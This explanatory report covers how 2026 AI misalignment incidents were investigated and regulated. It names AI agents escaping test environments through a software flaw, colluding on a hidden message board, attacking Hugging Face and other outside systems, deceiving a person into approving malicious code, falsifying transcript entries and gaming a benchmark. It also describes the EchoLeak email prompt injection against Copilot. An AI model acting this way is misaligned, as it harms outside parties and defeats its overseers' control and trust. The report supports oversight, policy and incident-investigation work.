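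Investigators can also remove the supposed cause and see whether the behavior disappears, but the result may depend on how they remove it. When Anthropic added an unambiguous line about the public internet just before Mythos 5 acted, the model abandoned its original route. Järviniemi and colleagues instead edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to resume its task. After they made 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

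Much of the difference may be due to where the information appeared, since Anthropic found that a reminder had less effect after the model had worked for a few more turns. An investigator who had tried only the first experiment could have concluded that a false belief was the whole cause. Fixing the network is an even weaker test of that conclusion. A model with no internet connection cannot attack real systems, whatever its reasons, so a year without incidents would not show that the operational explanation was right.

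To test whether omitting the training exercises was another cause, Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued from there with more exercises of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more exercises about 2.8. The omission probably contributed to the problem, but the remaining bias suggests it was not the only cause.

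An honest account should also state what it does not explain. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in about 2 to 3% of training episodes for most models but did not become more common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently. These findings do not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the models released after it.

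The improvement in those later models also needs an explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outside party in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

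## What must be reported to regulators

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain events to the authorities. But no law required OpenAI to explain the goblins or the flattering GPT-4o update, or Anthropic to describe Claude's "spiritual bliss". The laws define reportable events mainly by the harm they cause, so they usually leave out behavior that is strange but harmless. They may also leave out what a model does during a developer's own tests.

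### "Serious incident" in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes at least one of these outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" in how critical infrastructure is managed or operated
- a breach of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
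- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have criticized this definition because, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

Two articles require providers to report incidents that meet the definition. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must notify the authorities of the country where the incident occurred once it finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it has notified the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. OpenAI lost evidence through that kind of change when staff rebuilt the service that held its agents' messages, though Article 73 would probably not have covered an internal research tool.

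Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27 according to Lewis Silkin (2026), has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those covered by existing EU product laws. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it is postponed too.

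Article 55 matters more for models such as GPT and Claude. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning models so capable and widely used that their failures could affect society as a whole. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. This duty has applied since August 2025, and Orrick's list of changes includes no delay to it.

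The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, does. A signatory's first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Only the later reports must include a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company can therefore report an incident before it has an explanation, which should reduce the temptation to settle on one early.

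### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models," which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
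2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. Death or bodily injury results from "loss of control of a frontier model."
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

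A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

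Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm," according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The version of New York's law that legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to disclose each "safety incident" to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division, according to Willkie (2025). On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement that is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's four categories in nearly identical words but keeps a much shorter deadline.

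| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
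| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

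These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which can be later than the day the model misbehaves. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, 2026. If the event qualified under every rule, the company would have had until July 23 to report it under New York's law, July 25 under the Code and August 4 under California's. These dates are counted from July 20, although an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May.

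New York's reporting deadline may be the easiest to miss for a developer that misreads its own evidence. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A developer whose staff had those facts but drew the wrong conclusion might therefore already be late by the time it recognizes the incident.

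### Four cases under each definition

In the following table, we treat every rule as if it had been in force at the time, and we assume that each model was large enough to be covered.

| Case | EU "serious incident" | California and New York "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin habit | No, because it harmed nobody | No |
| GPT-4o update | Only if the flattery led to serious harm, such as to a user's health | Almost certainly not |
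| "Spiritual bliss" | No, because it harmed nobody | No, because Claude did not deceive Anthropic or evade its controls |
| 2026 intrusions by agents under test | Possibly, depending on the harm and on an exemption for testing | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion |

GPT-4o's flattery is the hardest of the four cases to classify under EU rules. The Code covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health, and the model had been fueling users' anger and urging impulsive actions. But OpenAI couldn't see what people did after using the model, so it would have had no specific harm to report unless a user or doctor told it about one.

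For the intrusions, the difficulty is deciding how much harm makes them reportable. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and names cyberattacks as an example, which fits an agent that breaks into another company's systems. However, the Code also adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a breach presumably must also lead to one of the four outcomes. It is unclear whether stolen credentials amount to serious harm to property.

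Under SB 53, an autonomous cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if its scale is enormous. The law's fourth category of reportable incident doesn't require an injury, but it does require the model to deceive its developer. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a "deceptive technique."

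None of these laws has a category for behavior a developer cannot explain. They would not have required anyone to report the discovery of emergent misalignment either.

### When the model was only being tested

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and reaches real systems. The German lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky has asked the Commission to clarify this as soon as possible.

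A developer can argue that the exemption applies because it meant to run a closed test and the model was unreleased. But Hugging Face's systems were real, and the company suffered the same intrusion whatever OpenAI had intended. The Act presumably excludes real-world tests from the exemption to protect outsiders, which favors the reading that the exemption does not apply. The Code also commits its signatories to tracking serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle," though a voluntary commitment cannot extend the reach of the Act.

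California's exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior." If a developer designs a test to get a model to disable its monitoring and the model does so, the developer need not report it. If the model does the same during an ordinary coding test, the exception does not apply. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

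The fourth category also leaves out deception aimed at anyone other than the developer. The UK's AISI ran a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. A Reuters report carried by Euronext says that in the worst of them, Anthropic's agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to persuade a person to approve it. This was plainly deceptive, but the target was an outsider. AISI found no real-world harm, so the episode would probably not count as a serious incident in the EU either.

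### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission learned of the summer's intrusions from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed it by July 31, and senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Foo, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same day that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office can interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

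In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the agents that turned a German wiki into a message board. PYMNTS notes that the Commission did not say when it received the report. The agents had taken over the site in the spring, and without a filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met any of the Code's deadlines.

In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information about models that had entered other organizations' systems. Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered these events, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) that by early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,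 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of yearly sales.

A 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws limit these fines to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model also has to report incidents, but it would not face these fines for failing to.

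American federal regulators have used older consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law and wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without first showing that an event meets a definition of "incident." In principle, it could ask about a persona shift or a flattering chatbot if a company had misled its customers about it.

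California's enforcement is harder to follow because reports to the state are exempt from its public records law. Developers and members of the public can file them through the portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must publish an annual report of anonymized totals, starting in 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

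### Databases and flaw reports

Voluntary systems accept a wider range of events. The OECD's definition of an AI incident resembles the EU's, but the harm doesn't have to be serious, and harm to communities or violations of labor and intellectual property rights also count. The OECD also defines an AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident." This second category is broad. OECD's *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), for example, describes regulators' worries about what a restricted model might do rather than an actual attack.

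By these definitions, the 2026 intrusions were at least hazards, and the GPT-4o update probably was too. The goblins still would not qualify, because without knowing the cause of this habit of speech, nobody could support the argument that it could plausibly lead to harm. According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align the EU's reporting with the OECD's. But that guidance does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk.

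The AI Incident Database classifies its entries by features such as the industry, the type of harm and whether the system was still in development. Ezell and colleagues argue that such labels are too general to reveal causes. For example, the database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias," but a developer could not tell from that label whether bad instructions to human raters caused the remarks. Two self-driving car accidents can also receive the same labels even if one car failed to detect another vehicle braking and the other misread a stop sign.

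Outside researchers can also report a flaw before it harms anyone. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories described the attack but not why the model followed the instructions or whether it had recognized them as malicious.

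Security researchers have reported software flaws for decades, but people who find odd behavior in AI models have had fewer places to report it. Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers accept standardized reports about many kinds of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. FLARE-AI, a reporting form that Longpre helped build in 2026, provides a standard format for the reports, but only developers can promise not to sue.

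### What a report on an agent should contain

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence an investigator would need to test each one. They divide the causes into three groups:

| Type of cause | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | A reward signal that favors flattery |
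| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A web page with hidden instructions |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | An agent that overlooks an error message |

An incident can have several causes. In Claude Mythos 5's attack during a security exercise, the prompt's false statement about internet access was a contextual factor, the omitted training exercises were a system factor, and the model made an error of understanding when it dismissed evidence that its targets were real. A report that recorded only the false statement would have supported Anthropic's mistaken conclusion in July.

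The report should give the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, along with settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can re-create the run. It should list each tool the agent had, what the tool allowed it to do and what access it needed. It should also include the activity log, with private details removed. The full log covers everything that entered or left each component, including the chain of thought.

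Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep more information than they report. If investigators ask, a developer should be able to produce complete logs, a history of changes to the model and its software, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. For severe incidents, investigators may also need secure access to the model. The Code calls for less detail about the agent's tools but requires companies to keep their incident records for at least five years.

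Privacy rules can make incidents harder to investigate by limiting how long conversations are stored. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a complaint arrives two months after a conversation, the record may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when an agent does risky work, such as making purchases. That would help with foreseeable dangers, but an anomaly could also appear in an ordinary conversation, such as one about recipes, whose logs would not be kept longer.

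The framework also fits some anomalies better than others. It defines a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task. Two copies of Claude that drifted into mysticism had no task, so an investigator would have to look for the cause in the system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues say their lists are incomplete and reporters should be able to add factors, so a developer could use the form without being able to explain the anomaly.

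### Reporting near misses and unexplained behavior

The argument for a lower reporting threshold is that regulators now hear about a problem only after it has caused harm, if at all. The Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. Drug regulators and aviation authorities collect reports earlier, before a problem has caused serious harm.

One burden on regulators is reading the reports. If AI developers sent as many as NASA's aviation reporting system receives, about 408 per working day, and two analysts each spent 20 minutes on every report, screening would take 272 hours a day. That would occupy 34 people working eight-hour days, nearly as many as the 38 staff the AI Office was adding. A regulator that fell behind might miss the few important reports.

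But the number of reports depends on what counts as one. The goblin habit appeared in a huge number of conversations, yet OpenAI could have described it on a single page. If ten developers each reported a dozen unexplained patterns every quarter, a regulator would receive 480 a year, or about two per working day. California's existing quarterly summaries of internal risk would be a suitable channel, though they currently cover only catastrophic risk.

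A more serious objection is that reporting rules create legal exposure for companies that look for problems. A developer has to report what it discovers, so one that avoids searching its records has less to report. Anthropic searched its transcripts and published what it found, and it now faces questions from regulators in the EU and the US. A competitor that never searched might have the same problem and attract no attention. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents fully.

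The EU has reduced this problem slightly. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Signatories of the Code also have to look for incidents in outside sources such as news stories, social media and research papers. But neither measure protects a company from being fined for what its report reveals. American pilots, by contrast, can avoid a penalty by reporting their own mistakes. Regulators could offer AI developers similar protection for near misses and unexplained behavior, and withhold it when a company has caused serious harm or concealed something.

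SB 53 also protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It prohibits retaliation against them for reporting a concern if they have reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A tester who only has a sense that a model is behaving slightly oddly could rarely meet that standard.

Reports can also expose trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat an exploit. California and New York therefore keep incident reports out of public records and remove sensitive details from their annual summaries. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report, but it limits who can learn from the reports. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyze detailed reports, and recommend releasing part of the data to the public. Companies usually have little to hide about harmless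 anomalies, and an anonymous count in an annual report would not have led other researchers to look for spiritual bliss in models besides Claude.

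## Investigation by outsiders

Regulators mostly learn about an incident from the developer whose model caused it. The developer keeps the records, decides which ones to search, and faces the consequences of whatever it finds. Even an honest developer may stop looking too early. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack on Hugging Face. Their investigation is the best test so far of how much outsiders can add.

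### Why a developer's own account may not be enough

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much depends on what a developer chooses to publish. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which the nonprofit evaluator METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of private figures. Few readers of the public version would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2, though the published statement wasn't false.

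Outsiders have to ask for the underlying records. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office called OpenAI's answers about the 2026 attacks "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had requested. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI's report "redacted many important details," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The usual objection to outside investigation is that only insiders have the knowledge and access to do it. An outsider has to learn how a laboratory's test software and internal tools fit together before they can understand the transcripts. Sharing records is also risky. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Every organization that holds a laboratory's secrets is another target for attackers. METR's *Updates* acknowledges two security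 incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

This is a good reason for outsiders to work with a company's staff, but a weak reason to leave the whole inquiry to that staff. Even preparing for an outside investigation can help. Anthropic's staff found a fourth intrusion while gathering material for METR.

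### METR's proposal

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way. METR wants companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

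The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the questions METR wants answered. Some concern the behavior itself:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people or collude with one another?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

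Other questions concern the cause. Did particular reinforcement learning runs reward the behavior? Did it emerge suddenly? Would the developer's planned fix reliably address the cause?

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, because a transcript cannot show what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Investigators would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run AI classifiers over the training data to count similar incidents. OpenAI did a simple version of this count when it searched its fine-tuning data for goblins. The most thorough inquiries would include ablation tests, in which engineers remove part of the training data and see whether the behavior changes.

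METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of model usage for the analysis.

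OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. Six of the team's seven questions resembled METR's own questions about behavior. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the problem. This was the question most likely to produce an explanation that did not involve the models' training, but it was a fair one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

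| What METR had proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because causes in training were out of scope |
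| Tests of whether agents would do worse things | None, because this was out of scope |

The investigators could not use the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had blocked access to it after the attack. The investigators were also not allowed to assess OpenAI's safeguards, planned remedies or internal investigation, so they could not examine why staff had missed the earlier signals.

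The choice of records affected what the investigators could learn. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, so agents that used the secret message board without attacking anyone would have been easy to miss. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for use of the board. To look for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the main week. But they had to start from OpenAI's copy of the board, so the check would not reveal messages that agents had sent elsewhere.

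To read every transcript in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered about 5% of the agents they were investigating. They did not notice some of Sol's errors for a while. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, as Anthropic's monitor had done with Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on its summaries.

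The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. The falsifications investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

Despite these limits, the inquiry changed what the public knew about the attack. In July, the most detailed figures came from Hugging Face, which had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That count did not show how many agents were cooperating. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

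According to earlier accounts, the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark was scored. A developer that only protected the answers would not have addressed this motive.

More evidence emerged after the inquiry ended. A September 9 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) mentions nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had since discovered. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* adds that researchers had reported at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used and the company had not disclosed.

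### Who controls what the public reads

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. They stated at the top of the report whether important information was missing, and marked one redaction about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

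Anthropic's terms for METR varied more during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

In September Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and on October 15 it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

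METR's list of updates shows two reviews of Anthropic's work in the three weeks after the announcement. Both assess parts of the August risk report, and neither investigates the four intrusions. The first is by Jurkovic and colleagues. The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5 as part of a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

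For that assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing evidence. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing, but they cannot evaluate it. A committee of the British Parliament asked for an unredacted copy of METR's main report on the subject. Anthropic's Pip White refused on December 4 because the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) acknowledged in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

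Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about safety are still too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. If they publish it, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly. Cotra concedes that redactions and limited time make full openness impossible. The report on OpenAI, for example, describes its methods but omits the investigators' prompts and code. It still quotes enough of the agents' reasoning for readers to dispute its interpretation, which is much harder to do with a redacted estimate of research speed.

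### Are such inquiries independent?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, point out that the only people known to have examined the attack "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." In a letter citing the *New York Times*, Senator Blumenthal complains that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The official period was longer, but his complaint about the data is nearly right.

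An evaluator that refuses payment from a company may still need its permission to investigate the next incident. That gives the evaluator a reason not to offend the company, even if nobody there asks for gentler wording.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent and think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. Their own experience partly supports this, since OpenAI gave them more days and more than four times as many transcripts when they found gaps in the data. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail, so the likely alternative was less information rather than a better inquiry. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, which covered part of what the August inquiry had left out.

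Access has therefore improved with repetition. METR also observed this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four companies allowed more access and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. But a company can still refuse the next request. The argument for accepting imperfect terms would be much stronger if a company renewed an evaluator's access after a finding that seriously hurt the company.

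Outside investigators can also inform lawmakers when a company won't. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. He stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear.

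### Government testers

Government testers do not depend on AI companies for money, and they can produce their own evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading example. Meserole (2026), in testimony for an industry group, cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyberattack abilities. AISI's exercises with Mythos 5 were more important for explaining a model's behavior. These exercises, which did not require Anthropic's logs, cast doubt on the company's July verdict.

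However, testers see only what a model does in their tests. OpenAI's agents used message boards during training for weeks before the attack, and most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A tester who received only finished products would have seen neither. White calls Anthropic's work with AISI a partnership, which suggests that this access also depends on cooperation.

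Some American lawmakers want the government to play a larger role. At a hearing a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell argued for strong federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits, according to a Reuters article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, so a company could not choose a friendly but unqualified firm. But a security audit mainly examines the barriers around a model and might not explain why the model tried to get past them.

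### The National Transportation Safety Board

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal agency modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, question employees and hire outside experts. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. A similar duty might have saved the messages that OpenAI's staff erased in July, before fifteen states told the company to preserve evidence.

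The NTSB draws on inside knowledge through its party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and other organizations with technical expertise to help collect facts under its direction. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can submit their own conclusions, but the board alone determines the probable cause. When OpenAI was under investigation, by contrast, the company itself set the questions and the dates.

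The NTSB also does not decide who is liable or impose fines, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore risk less by being frank with it, though courts can still establish liability from other evidence.

AI developers have no equivalent of aviation's protected safety inquiries. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and 42 state attorneys general have opened a broader investigation of the company. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit," but its lawyers have reason to worry about what its engineers tell outside investigators. Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Judging by aviation, such liability can coexist with a protected safety inquiry, provided that different bodies handle the two.

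Like the reporting laws, such an AI agency would probably miss anomalies that harm nobody, because Arnold and Llerena want it to investigate only when clear triggers are met. An outsider already working inside the laboratory could follow up these cases without waiting for a trigger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access on the grounds that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the final tests. An embedded evaluator might hear about a tester's unease the same week and could ask for the records before anyone deleted them. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their expectations. Laboratories could reduce that risk by rotating evaluators, but the new ones would lack some of the inside knowledge that made their predecessors useful.
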